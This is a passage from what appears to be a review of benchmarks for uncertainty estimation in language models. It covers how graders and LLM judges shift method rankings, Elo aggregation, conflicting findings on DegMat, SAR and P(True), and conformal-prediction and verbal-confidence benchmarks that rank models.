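| Probability of the least likely token | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| MSP on the greedy answer | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Answer length | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Semantic entropy, adjusted for length | 0.562 | 0.667 |
| TokenSAR | 0.062 | 0.062 |

The method in the top row scores an answer only by its least likely token, and changing the grader quadruples its success rate. A team can inflate its results in the same way without intending to mislead, if it picks its correctness function while developing its method and stops when the results look good.

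LLM judges leave less room for this, but a single judge still adds noise because its verdict can change with the model, the instructions or a second run. Ielanskyi and colleagues collected up to 14 judgements per answer, computed a method's AUROC separately for each judge, and measured how much it varied. With one judge the standard deviation reached 0.04, giving a 95 percent interval of about ±0.08, as large as many of the gaps between methods. Averaging the AUROCs from four judges halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten judges added little. All the judging cost about $40.

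Averaging AUROCs across judges makes a result depend less on the choice of judge, but labeling errors still pull the average toward 0.5. If three judges each mislabel one answer in ten, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 under each judge, so the average is also 0.74. If their errors are independent, a majority vote on each label is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time, and the AUROC computed from those votes is 0.78. Real judges tend to mislabel the same answers, so a vote would gain less than this. The choice of judge also matters less in some settings. For example, Agnimo and colleagues got nearly the same ranking from two judges.

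### Elo ratings instead of average rank

Once every panel has its AUROCs, someone has to turn them into one ranking. LM-Polygraph's developers use the average value and the average rank. Ielanskyi and colleagues use Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each method is a player, and each panel is a possible game between two methods, which the one with the higher AUROC wins. If methods A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected result for A is

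$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

and after each game A's rating changes to

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets the size of the step. All methods start at 1,000. A computer draws a panel and two methods at random, updates both ratings, and repeats this 100,000 times with $K = 2$. The final rating is the average over the last 1,000 steps.

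If A is rated 1,100 and B is rated 1,000, A's expected result is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 0.64. If A wins the next game, it gains 2 × 0.36 = 0.72 points, and if it loses, it drops 1.28. The ratings settle where gains and losses cancel out, so a lead of 100 points means A wins on about 64 percent of panels. A lead of 400 means about ten wins for each loss.

Elo ratings are easier to interpret than an average rank of, say, 4.4. But when every method runs on every panel, Elo ranks the methods in the same order as average rank, apart from random fluctuation, because both depend only on how many games each method wins. Both also ignore margins, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.2.

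Elo's main advantage over an average rank is that it adjusts for the strength of each method's opponents, which matters when the methods have run on different panels. Suppose A beats B on three-quarters of trivia panels, and B beats C on three-quarters of programming panels. Odds of three to one correspond to 191 points, so A ends up 382 points above C. This predicts that A would beat C on 90 percent of panels, although no panel has included both. But the prediction assumes that a method is about equally strong on trivia and on programming, and the correlations of around 0.1 between the rankings on Agnimo and colleagues' four tasks are strong evidence against that.

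Ielanskyi and colleagues calculated separate ratings for each type of task, which avoids some of this problem. No method was best in every setting. Adjusting for length hurt performance in nearly every setting, and giving more weight to important tokens hurt it in most. Simple methods were often competitive, especially outside question answering. All the methods did badly on base models, so a random score earned a high rating there. An overall rating that combines base and instruction-tuned models hides this.

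### How good a judge has to be

*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026), the largest follow-up that year, surveyed 67 papers published between 2020 and March 2026 in the main archive of computational linguistics. To decide whether answers were correct, 26 papers used LLM judges, the most common method, while 19 used word overlap and 6 used human labels. Of the 61 papers with an automatic grader, 14 checked it against human judgments.

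They then tested 7 uncertainty methods on 4 small models and 3 sets of 100 questions. A person graded every answer, and Ilia and Aziz treated the ranking of methods from these grades as the true one. They compared it with the rankings from many automatic graders, including GPT-5.4 mini, and sorted the graders by F1 against the human labels. This table averages the published positions over all 12 combinations of model and question set (11 for the middle group).

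| Grader's F1 | Average position of the truly best method | Average position of the truly worst method |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Below 0.3 | 4.4 | 4.1 |

If seven methods were ranked at random, each would place fourth on average. The rankings from the worst graders, which on one panel included exact match and a strict form of BLEU, were close to random and so gave almost no information about which method was better.

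Ilia and Aziz conclude that grading errors lower the scores of the best methods most. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 under human grading and lost 0.11 on average even with good graders. The lowest-ranked method, at 0.69, lost 0.07. Some of this difference follows from the formula for random errors, under which a score of 0.92 falls by 0.084 at $p = 0.1$ and a score of 0.69 falls by 0.038. Luck probably contributes too, since the method that ranks first on only 100 human labels is likely to score lower on any other set of labels.

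Neither explanation accounts for the cases in which a weak method's score rose. With Qwen 2.5 7B on TriviaQA, predictive entropy was last with an AUROC of 0.67, but under the worst graders it averaged 0.96 and nearly always came first. Random grading errors would have lowered its score. The score probably rose because this version of predictive entropy counts how often the same string appears among ten samples. A model that answers with a bare name repeats it exactly and matches the reference exactly, so both the entropy and the grade depend on the form of the answer.

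Among graders with an F1 of 0.8 to 0.9, some reproduced the ranking of uncertainty methods based on human labels much better than others. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.1 was one of the three best graders, along with two LLM judges. Its mistakes seemed to lower the score of verbalized confidence, while GPT-5.4 mini's seemed to lower that of sequence probability. Ilia and Aziz therefore advise researchers to label a sample by hand and check a grader's ranking of the methods, as well as its labels, against the human results. In their tests, a small number of labels was enough to tell good graders from bad ones. Their evidence is limited to short answers from models of at most eight billion parameters, and one person did all the grading in most combinations of model and dataset.

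### What can still go wrong with a judge

If the same model judges the answers and takes part in an uncertainty method, its mistakes can make the method look better than it is. Santilli and colleagues raise this concern about their own recommendation but argue that a good judge makes too few errors for the effect to be large. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, in which the judge decides only whether an answer matches the reference. Qwen 2.5 32B labels the training answers and Llama 3.1 70B labels the test answers, so a trained detector can't score higher by learning biases specific to the first judge, though it could still benefit from any biases the two share.

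Santilli and colleagues also suspect that style affects the scores. A judge may prefer certain vocabulary or a confident tone, and verbalized methods may respond to the same features. None of these studies measured this, and a length check wouldn't reveal it.

A judge that compares answers with a reference can be no more accurate than the reference. Ielanskyi and colleagues examined the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most and found obvious faults in most of them. One question had the accepted answer "(Wild) at", apparently a garbled "Wild Cat", and another asked who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year" without giving the year. They suggest using disagreement between judges to find and remove such questions. That would also remove some sound questions whose answers are hard to grade, so someone should read the flagged questions before removing any.

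The instructions given to a judge can matter more than its size. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested judges on COLLIE, a set of writing tasks with rules that a program can check, such as limits on a text's form. The standard prompt asks whether an answer means the same as the reference, which is the wrong question here because two texts can both obey the rules and mean entirely different things. Only the largest judges, and only when asked whether the answer was correct, gave scores that ranked the uncertainty methods similarly to the exact check.

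Long answers are even harder to score. Santilli and colleagues found that length didn't affect LLM judges, but they tested only single-sentence answers. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four strong judges on six datasets of long texts. Accuracy generally fell as the texts got longer on three of the datasets, while the other three showed no such simple pattern. *Penalizing Length* (2025) cites earlier findings that LLM judges can prefer longer texts regardless of quality, and that learned measures of translation quality are also sensitive to length. A benchmark of summaries or reports could therefore have a length bias like the one ROUGE-L introduces in trivia benchmarks.

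Tasks whose answers can be checked exactly don't need a judge. Ielanskyi and colleagues use COLLIE and programming problems, where an answer is right if the code passes all its tests. This removes random grading errors and hidden biases, though the tests may miss some errors. It also limits the range of tasks, and a method that predicts failing code well may still do badly on questions about history.

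## Where independent comparisons disagree

Comparisons of uncertainty methods reach conflicting conclusions. Vashurin and colleagues single out SAR as effective for short and long outputs, while Agnimo and colleagues rank CCP first. Ou and colleagues concluded in June 2026 that DegMat and EigV consistently outperform the other methods. The teams chose different tasks, models, graders and summary measures, and in several cases readers can tell from the published numbers which of these choices caused the disagreement.

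### Twenty-one methods, with and without reasoning

Ou and colleagues tested 16 methods on answers the model gave directly and on answers it gave after chain-of-thought prompting, which tells the model to write out its reasoning first. For the reasoned answers, they added five methods designed for that setting. The models were Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3. On DeepSeek-V3 they ran only seven black-box methods, and only on direct answers.

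The overall ranking averages seven measures over the four small models. DegMat and EigV came first both on direct answers and with reasoning. MSP was next on direct answers but fell ten places with reasoning, while semantic entropy rose six.

The average does not show the large difference between the two model families. This table gives AUROC on TriviaQA, first for direct answers and then for answers with reasoning.

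| Method | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.85 / 0.65 | 0.62 / 0.67 | 0.60 / 0.60 |
| Perplexity | 0.71 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.64 | 0.63 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.60 |
| DegMat | 0.70 / 0.84 | 0.76 / 0.88 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.84 / 0.86 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 / 0.81 | 0.75 / 0.86 | 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.81 / 0.83 |
| P(True) | 0.65 / 0.63 | 0.86 / 0.70 | 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.49 / 0.49 |

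On direct answers, DegMat beat MSP by at least 0.19 with both Llama models, but with Qwen3 4B it trailed MSP by 0.09 and P(True) had the best score. DegMat or EigV had the highest AUROC in four of the study's 15 direct-answer panels, all with Llama models, and in four of its 12 reasoned-answer panels. At least nine methods came first in at least one panel. BSDetector, which combines agreement between samples with the model's assessment of its own answer, always came first on reasoned mathematics, scoring between 0.71 and 0.93 against 0.67 to 0.88 for DegMat.

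DegMat and EigV also hardly count as two winners. On 8 of the 12 reasoned panels their results are identical on all seven measures.

The seven measures also overlap. AUARC averages the accuracy of the remaining answers as a system discards more of the doubtful ones, which is the quantity $A$ in the formula for PRR. AURC averages the error rate of the same answers. In many rows of the results, the two add up to 1 to within 0.01, so the overall average counts one result twice. Three more of the seven measure calibration, which depends on the method used to convert raw scores into confidences.

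AUARC also rises whenever the model gets more questions right, even if the uncertainty scores are no better. The published figures imply that Qwen3 1.7B solved about 2 percent of the school mathematics problems when it answered directly and about 70 percent after reasoning. On the reasoned answers, a method based on the highest token probability had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, yet its AUARC rose from 0.02 to 0.71. Ou and colleagues report that reasoning improved the methods' ranking scores on mathematics by 33 percent on average. Part of that gain comes from better answers rather than better uncertainty scores. AUROC doesn't have this problem, and it still shows a large gain for sampling, with DegMat going from 0.46 to 0.88 with this model.

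The same effect makes the methods look better on DeepSeek-V3. A strong model answers most trivia questions correctly, which raises AUARC but leaves few errors to detect. Ou and colleagues write that the methods performed better on DeepSeek-V3 than on the small models for trivia and mathematics. By AUROC, however, the methods performed worse on trivia. DegMat scored 0.57, its lowest across the five models, and the highest score was BSDetector's 0.58.

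Eccentricity's low scores in the study by Ou and colleagues look like the result of a programming error. The method had AUROCs of 0.19 to 0.22 on all four reasoned TriviaQA panels. Reversing its scores would give 0.78 to 0.81, close to DegMat, and Yaldiz and colleagues measured 0.81 for Eccentricity on TriviaQA with Llama 3 8B. Ou and colleagues' code most likely treats high uncertainty as high confidence, so the poor Eccentricity results in their study shouldn't count against the method.

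Ou and colleagues also propose a "scaling law", under which larger models have lower uncertainty and tend to be better calibrated. They tested only two sizes from each family, which is weak evidence for a law. Lower average uncertainty also doesn't necessarily mean better calibration, since a model could become more confident without becoming more accurate. DegMat's calibration error on reasoned trivia hardly changed with size, going from 0.134 to 0.131 for Qwen3 and from 0.044 to 0.047 for Llama.

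### Confidence from models trained to reason

Developers train some models, such as DeepSeek-R1, to reason before they answer, rather than relying on a prompt to make them write out their steps. The version of *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025) accepted in August 2026 benchmarks seven models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2. It focuses mainly on calibration and doesn't test DegMat, SAR, CCP or P(True). For five of the models, the researchers used the probability of the answer, adjusted for its length. For DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, they only asked the model to state its confidence in words, from "very low" to "very high", and converted the words to numbers.

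| Dataset | GPT-5.2, AUROC | GPT-5.2, ECE | DeepSeek-R1, AUROC | DeepSeek-R1, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.595 | 0.201 | 0.594 | 0.067 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.672 | 0.156 | 0.381 | 0.325 |
| Natural Questions | 0.648 | 0.342 | 0.488 | 0.153 |

Neither model's stated confidence is much use for finding errors. When the prompt also asked DeepSeek-R1 to reason step by step, its ECE on Natural Questions fell to 0.073, the lowest of any verbalized result there, but its AUROC was 0.500. Its confidence was close to its accuracy on average but did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The short scale of words may be part of the reason, because it produces many ties.

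Abbasli and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-R1's calibration to its reasoning training. That is a guess, because the models they compare also differ in size, data and the rest of their training.

The study's grading makes the effect of reasoning hard to judge. It counts an answer as right if its BLEU score against the reference passes 0.3, and also uses exact match. When GPT-4 reasoned before answering trivia questions, its average BLEU fell from 0.721 to 0.051, which the study attributes to the longer text. Exact match probably decided many of the labels. Llama 3.1 8B's average BLEU on TriviaQA was 0.041, so at most 14 percent of its answers could have passed the cut-off, yet its Brier score (the mean squared error of the confidences) and its ECE are consistent with each other only if about half the answers counted as right.

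On Natural Questions, semantic entropy had the best calibration for Llama 3.1 and Mistral, with an ECE of 0.02 to 0.03, but on TriviaQA it did not consistently beat methods that need only one answer. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant fitted on held-out questions, cut Qwen 2.5's ECE on Natural Questions from 0.539 to 0.016 without changing its AUROC of 0.617. On the same questions, it raised Llama 3.1's ECE from 0.197 to 0.437.

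The team ran no sampling methods on DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5.2, so it is unclear whether DegMat's gains when Ou and colleagues prompted small models to reason would carry over to models like these.

### Sending doubtful questions to a larger model

Chuang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Confident or Seek Stronger*, judged uncertainty methods by how well they work when a small model on a phone answers the questions it is sure about and passes the rest to a more expensive large model on a server. They tested eight methods on 14 datasets with eight small models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and used either Llama 3.1 70B or GPT-4o mini as the large model.

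If a small model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and a large one answers 90 percent of the questions it receives correctly, sending the large model 20 questions at random raises the total to 74, because the small model already had 14 of them right and the large model gets 18 right. If a good uncertainty method picks 20 questions of which the small model got 15 wrong, the total rises to 83. In practice, the large model also fails more often on hard questions, so the gain is smaller. This measure resembles the version of PRR in which a person corrects each rejected answer, except that the replacement can be wrong.

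Three methods consistently ranked highest: a probe trained on labelled answers from the same dataset, the same kind of probe trained on the other 13 datasets, and perplexity. A probe is a small neural network that reads the model's hidden states. Asking the model for its confidence consistently performed poorly. P(True) matched correctness well for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, but failed for the same model on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. With a good method, a small model's most confident answers can be nearly as accurate as a large model's. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, a model with 4 billion parameters almost matched GPT-4o mini on the fifth of questions where the smaller model was most confident.

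The choice of datasets helps explain why perplexity did so well. At least nine of the 14 have a fixed set of answers, and Vashurin and colleagues also found token probabilities strong and sampling weak in that format. The only sampling method tested was a version of DegMat that compares five answers by the words they share, so the result is weak evidence about versions that compare meanings.

Chuang and colleagues also found that a model's confidence scores have nearly the same distribution on every dataset. They set thresholds on a mixture of 13 datasets, applied them to a fourteenth, and got routing results close to those from thresholds set on the new data. Bakman and colleagues found that thresholds set on mathematics often failed on trivia. Both results can hold because the two teams measured different things. If the distribution stays the same, a threshold that sends 20 percent of questions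 to the large model will send about 20 percent of new ones. It can still miss most of the errors, and Bakman and colleagues measured how well thresholds catch errors. A distribution that stays the same while accuracy changes between datasets is also a sign of poor calibration, because the average confidence can't match the accuracy on every dataset.

### The verdicts side by side

A dash marks a method that a study did not test or did not single out.

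| Method | Vashurin and colleagues | Agnimo and colleagues | Ielanskyi and colleagues | Ou and colleagues | Chuang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Ties for best on question answering, weak on long outputs | Close to the best | Often competitive | Near the top on direct answers, fell ten places with reasoning | Perplexity, its length-adjusted relative, in the top three |
| CCP | Ties with MSP on question answering, best on single claims | Best overall | – | – | – |
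| DegMat | Best on short free-text answers, weak on multiple choice and mathematics | Ties for best on short answers, below chance on document tasks | – | Best overall, with EigV | Word-overlap version behind the top three |
| SAR | Steadiest on summaries and translations | – | Token weighting usually hurt | – | – |
| Semantic entropy | Good on summaries, middling elsewhere | Middling | Better with a length adjustment on question answering | Middling, better with reasoning | – |
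| P(True) | Near or below chance on base models | At chance | – | Best on trivia with Qwen3 4B, at chance with Llama 3.2 3B | Varies by dataset |
| Density-based | Near chance except on mathematics | Worst | – | – | – |

Santilli and colleagues add mainly to the first row, since MSP was among the methods whose rank changed most when the correctness function changed. Abbasli and colleagues add the semantic entropy results described above.

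### DegMat: overall winner or short-answer specialist

Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the tasks tested. On short questions with free-text answers, the LM-Polygraph team and Agnimo and colleagues ranked DegMat first or tied for first, as did Ou and colleagues for the Llama models. Other teams saw DegMat fail on multiple-choice questions and on questions answered from a supplied document, but Ou and colleagues' benchmark includes neither. It covers trivia, mathematics and 164 programming problems, and most methods were close to chance on the programming problems. Adding a multiple-choice dataset to that benchmark would probably shrink DegMat's lead.

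The gap between DegMat and MSP on direct trivia answers also depends on the model. With the same dataset and code, it ranges from 0.24 in DegMat's favour to 0.09 in MSP's. Ou and colleagues don't explain why token probabilities worked so much worse with Llama 3.2 than with Qwen3.

The summary measure also contributed to the disagreement, because calibration accounts for three of the seven votes in the overall ranking. BSDetector beat DegMat in AUROC on every panel of reasoned mathematics, but DegMat was usually better calibrated there. For Qwen3 1.7B, DegMat's ECE was 0.04 and BSDetector's was 0.14.

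The two studies disagree even on GSM8K, which both used, so task mix can't explain that result. In the LM-Polygraph study, DegMat trailed MSP there by 0.08 on one model and 0.13 on the other. Ou and colleagues found DegMat ahead of MSP by 0.08 to 0.21 on all four models when the answers included reasoning. Both sets of answers contained worked solutions. One possible cause is whether the helper model compared whole solutions or only final answers. Two correct solutions can take different steps, so comparing whole solutions makes agreement look weaker. Another possible cause is that the models differed in how many problems they solved. Nobody has tested either explanation, and doing so would require scoring one set of samples both ways.

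### SAR: steady method or harmful weighting

The two sides mostly evaluate different formulas here. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that putting extra weight on important tokens usually hurt performance, but they tested TokenSAR, only the first of SAR's two stages. In LM-Polygraph's version of the full method, the second stage multiplies the support from similar samples by 1,000, so this support can far outweigh a sample's own probability. The full method is therefore closer to a measure of agreement than to a reweighted perplexity, and evidence against the weighting is only weak evidence against the full method.

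Ou and colleagues did not run SAR, but they ran MARS, which also gives more weight to tokens that matter for meaning. With the small models, MARS had a higher AUROC than perplexity on 14 of 24 panels and a lower one on 10. The differences go both ways within each dataset, so weighting tokens looks neither useful nor clearly harmful in this study.

SAR is considered steady mostly because of its average rank in the LM-Polygraph study, but its average PRR on summaries and translations in that study was no better than DegMat's. A method that often comes third or fourth can have a good average rank even if its gains are usually small. SAR also did well on trivia and mathematics in TruthTorchLM's test, which supports the view that it is a safe choice. It is not known whether the full method would also do well with Ielanskyi and colleagues' panel of judges.

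### P(True): useless or only for large models

The original explanation for P(True)'s failures was that the models were too small, because its inventors saw it work on very large ones. Qwen3 4B is a clear counterexample. On direct trivia answers its P(True) had an AUROC of 0.86, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 0.73 in TruthTorchLM's test and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.77. Llama 3.2 3B, only slightly smaller than Qwen3 4B, scored 0.49 in the same study. Model family clearly matters, but the studies don't isolate which parts of training make the difference. Instruction tuning is the leading candidate, because P(True) did much better with the tuned models in the LM-Polygraph study. However, that comparison also switched to a black-box version of the method.

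The type of question and the form of the answer also affect the results. Results for Phi-3.5-mini varied by dataset, and the result for Qwen3 4B on trivia fell from 0.86 to 0.70 when the model reasoned before answering.

Some of P(True)'s other good results in Ou and colleagues' study may come from a different set of answers. On direct mathematics answers from Qwen3 4B, P(True) had an AUARC of 0.38. The methods that ranked answers at about chance had an AUARC of about 0.04, which is therefore roughly the share of problems the model solved. If a model is right on a share $a$ of questions, the highest AUARC that any ranking can reach is about

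$$a\,(1 - \ln a)$$

because a perfect ranking keeps only right answers until it runs out of them. For $a = 0.04$ this is 0.17. P(True)'s 0.38 is impossible unless the team scored it on other answers or other grades, perhaps because its prompt led the model to solve more problems. Verbalized confidence has the same problem, with 0.31. The trivia result for Qwen3 4B looks sound by this test, since P(True) and MSP have similar AUROCs and similar AUARCs there.

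### Adjusting for length

Vashurin and colleagues found that perplexity did better than MSP on summaries and worse on translations. Ielanskyi and colleagues concluded that adjusting for length hurt in nearly every setting, although in their question-answering results the adjusted form of semantic entropy ranked in the top three far more often than the plain form.

Ou and colleagues' tables help to settle part of this. On direct answers from the small models, perplexity had the higher AUROC on seven of 12 panels and MSP on five. On reasoned answers, which are much longer, MSP had the higher AUROC on 11 of 12. But MSP's overall rank fell sharply with reasoning because its calibration was poor. The probability of a long answer is close to zero even when the answer is right. On reasoned mathematics from Qwen3 4B, which solved about 83 percent of the problems, MSP had an ECE of 0.82 against 0.06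 for perplexity, but a higher AUROC, at 0.66 against 0.60.

Length adjustment therefore makes the score easier to read as a probability, but in this study it made the score worse at ranking the worst answers first. Fitting a conversion from MSP scores to probabilities would give usable confidences without changing the ranking.

MSP may have ranked better because models write longer solutions to harder problems, which makes answer length a sign of error. Agnimo and colleagues found that longer answers to document tasks had more errors, but Ou and colleagues did not include answer length as a baseline, so this explanation remains a guess for reasoned answers. Grading could also create the same pattern artificially if the correctness function marks long answers wrong, as ROUGE-L does. Ou and colleagues don't say how they graded trivia answers, but mathematics answers have a final number to check,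 and MSP still beat perplexity on all four panels of reasoned mathematics.

### What the teams agree on

Vashurin and colleagues found that density-based methods did badly at finding wrong answers, and so did Agnimo and colleagues, but the two teams ran the same code, so their results are not fully independent. Ou, Abbasli, Chuang and their colleagues did not test these methods. The hidden states do contain useful information, since the probes that Chuang and colleagues trained on them ranked highest, but distance from training examples seems to be a poor way to extract it.

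Simple token-probability baselines do well on short answers. MSP or perplexity ranked near the top in the LM-Polygraph study, in Agnimo and colleagues' test of short factual answers, in the routing benchmark, and in Ou and colleagues' ranking for direct answers. Some of these teams wrote their own code and used different graders, so this agreement is more convincing than the one on density. There are still large exceptions. With Llama 3.2 3B on trivia, MSP scored 0.60 and DegMat 0.84, so a developer relying on MSP would have missed most of the available signal.

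Small models are poor at stating their own confidence. Vashurin and colleagues advise against asking them for it, and Chuang and colleagues found that doing so worked poorly across eight models. Results for larger models conflict. Goloburda and colleagues measured a PRR of 0.86 for GPT-4.1 on questions with one answer, while Abbasli and colleagues measured an AUROC of about 0.6 for GPT-5.2 on trivia. The prompts, scales and graders all differed, and no study has tested both models with the same procedure.

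## Benchmarks that rank models instead of methods

The comparisons so far keep the models' answers fixed and change the uncertainty method. Other benchmarks apply one uncertainty measure to every model and rank the models. These rankings help someone choosing between models see which model's confidence better predicts whether its answers are right.

A ranking of models by their uncertainty estimates is easy to confuse with a ranking by accuracy. Suppose model A answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and reports 90 percent confidence every time. Model B answers 60 correctly, and reports 100 percent confidence in those and 0 percent in the rest. Both have a calibration error of zero. A is more accurate, but only B's confidence shows which answers to discard. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one point, and B declines the 40 questions it would get wrong, A scores 80 and B scores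 60. If a wrong answer loses five points, A scores 40 and B still scores 60. Any single score that combines accuracy and confidence includes a choice like the size of this penalty.

### Conformal prediction

*Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark of this kind. It turns five tasks into multiple-choice questions: exam questions, reading comprehension, everyday inference, choosing a reply in a dialogue, and choosing a summary. Each task has 10,000 questions with six options, two of which are always "I don't know" and "None of the above". The main comparison covers 11 open models with 6 to 14 billion parameters, from nine model series.

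They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which gives a set of options for each question instead of one answer. The sets have to contain the right answer at a rate that the user picks in advance, here 90 percent. A model that often gives the right answer a low probability needs large sets to reach that rate, so the average set size is the measure of uncertainty. The procedure has three steps:

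1. Take a set of calibration questions with known answers. Score each one as one minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. A high score means that the model did badly.
2. Choose an error rate $\alpha$ and sort the $n$ scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
3. For a new question, score every option in the same way and keep those at or below the threshold.

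With 19 calibration questions and an error rate of 10 percent, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new question contains every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives the six options probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.12, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, the set contains the first two.

The guarantee holds because, if the new question is drawn from the same source as the 19 calibration questions, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. It lies above the 18th smallest calibration score only if it takes one of the top two places, which happens 10 percent of the time. This is true for good and bad models alike. The 10 percent is an average over questions, so the sets may miss more often on hard questions and less often on easy ones. The guarantee fails if the new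 questions come from a different source.

Ye and colleagues averaged the results over three prompts and two scoring methods. The second, adaptive prediction sets, adds up the probabilities from the most likely option down to the one being scored. In the example above, the second option would score 0.80 and the third 0.92. This method usually produces larger sets than the first.

### More accurate but less certain

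The table gives the averages over the five tasks.

| Model | Accuracy | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 74.0% | 2.17 |
| Yi-6B | 69.0% | 2.36 |
| Gemma-7B | 65.7% | 2.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.1% | 2.43 |
| Llama-2-13B | 60.4% | 2.56 |
| Qwen-7B | 59.9% | 2.63 |
| InternLM-7B | 49.3% | 3.41 |
| Llama-2-7B | 46.5% | 3.09 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 45.9% | 3.13 |
| MPT-7B | 27.2% | 3.57 |
| Falcon-7B | 24.8% | 3.75 |

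The scale is effectively narrower than six options because the two fixed options are never right. A model that guesses among the other four needs 3.6 options on average to reach 90 percent coverage, and MPT and Falcon need about that many.

The best-known conclusion of Ye and colleagues is that a more accurate model can be less certain. This hardly happens on average. Ranking the models by average accuracy and by average size of their prediction sets gives the same order except for InternLM, which drops from seventh to ninth. It happens more often on single tasks. In 34 of the 275 possible comparisons between two models on one task, about one in eight, the more accurate model had the larger sets. InternLM is involved in 11 of the 34.

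Some of the striking cases are also weaker than they look. Qwen-14B answered 91.0 percent of the everyday-inference questions correctly and Yi-6B answered 76.5 percent, yet Qwen's sets averaged 2.02 options and Yi's 1.88. Qwen could have reached the required 90 percent coverage with its first choice alone, so the extra options probably come from the second scoring method. A very accurate model often gives the right answer a probability near 1, which raises that method's threshold enough to let in unlikely options. Qwen's sets also exceeded the coverage requirement by more, containing the right answer 95.3 percent of the time against 92.4 percent for Yi's.

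InternLM is a more convincing example. On summaries it was more accurate than Falcon (34.4 against 24.7 percent), but its sets averaged 4.47 options, well above the level of guessing. Accuracy depends only on a model's first choice, while set size depends on how little probability the model gives the right answer on the questions where it does worst. InternLM must have given the right answer very little probability on some of those questions.

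Ye and colleagues also found that larger models aren't always more certain. Qwen-72B was more accurate than Qwen-14B on reading comprehension and dialogue but had larger sets. Training Llama 2 to follow instructions made the sets larger at every model size, even where it raised accuracy. Larger sets aren't necessarily a fault, because a less certain model may also be less overconfident.

To include commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities, the team estimated them by asking each exam question 50 times and counting the answers. GPT-4 had an accuracy of 81.8 percent and an average set size of 1.65 options, against 63.0 percent and 3.05 for GPT-3.5. The team checked this estimate on Qwen-72B, whose sets averaged 2.43 options with sampling and 2.33 with its real probabilities.

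The method is much weaker on open-ended answers. On TriviaQA, Ye and colleagues drew 20 answers per question and built the sets from those. A set can't contain the right answer if none of the 20 is right, and actual coverage ranged from 77 to 89 percent. Llama-2-13B had smaller sets than the more accurate Qwen-72B (2.40 against 2.63), but Qwen's sets contained the right answer more often, so the sizes aren't comparable.

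### Choosing a confidence band

In *UBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), models state their confidence directly. The benchmark has 11,978 questions from 24 existing datasets on language, knowledge, understanding and reasoning. Each question comes with one proposed answer, which may be right or wrong. The model picks one of ten bands, from 0–10 to 90–100 percent, for the chance that the answer is right. This takes one query per question and works on any chat model.

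The benchmark ranks 20 models by their average score on four versions of calibration error, where lower is better. The four are ECE; maximum calibration error (MCE), which is the gap in the worst band; ACE, which adjusts for the different confidence ranges; and a version of ACE with a confidence threshold.

| Model | Overall place | ECE | MCE | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 13.6 | 47.8 | 25.9 |
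| Qwen-max | 2 | 18.5 | 45.1 | 26.7 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 3 | 19.8 | 47.8 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6 | 13.0 | 54.7 | 29.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 21.2 | 56.5 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15 | 18.6 | 60.5 | 34.6 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 20 | 25.2 | 70.3 | 40.7 |

Qwen2.5-72B ranks first on ECE but sixth overall. In both the Llama 3.1 and InternLM2.5 series, the larger model did better on ECE than the smaller one. Wang and colleagues' finding that larger models in these series were less reliable, which seems to support Ye and colleagues, comes from the other measures. The version of ACE with a threshold contributed most, followed by MCE, which can depend on a few answers in one band.

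The prompt mattered even more. The standard prompt tells the model to play a role and to reason step by step. Taking out both instructions changed the order of the three models that the team tested this way:

| Model | Average error, full prompt | Average error, without both instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4-flash | 28.8 | 39.7 |
| GLM4-chat-9B | 30.1 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4 | 30.1 | 32.1 |

GLM4-flash fell from first to last. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, also changed the rankings. At a temperature near zero, GPT-4 had an average error of 26.8 and GLM4-chat-9B had 30.1. At 2.0, GPT-4's error rose to 36.2 and GLM4-chat-9B's fell to 21.1.

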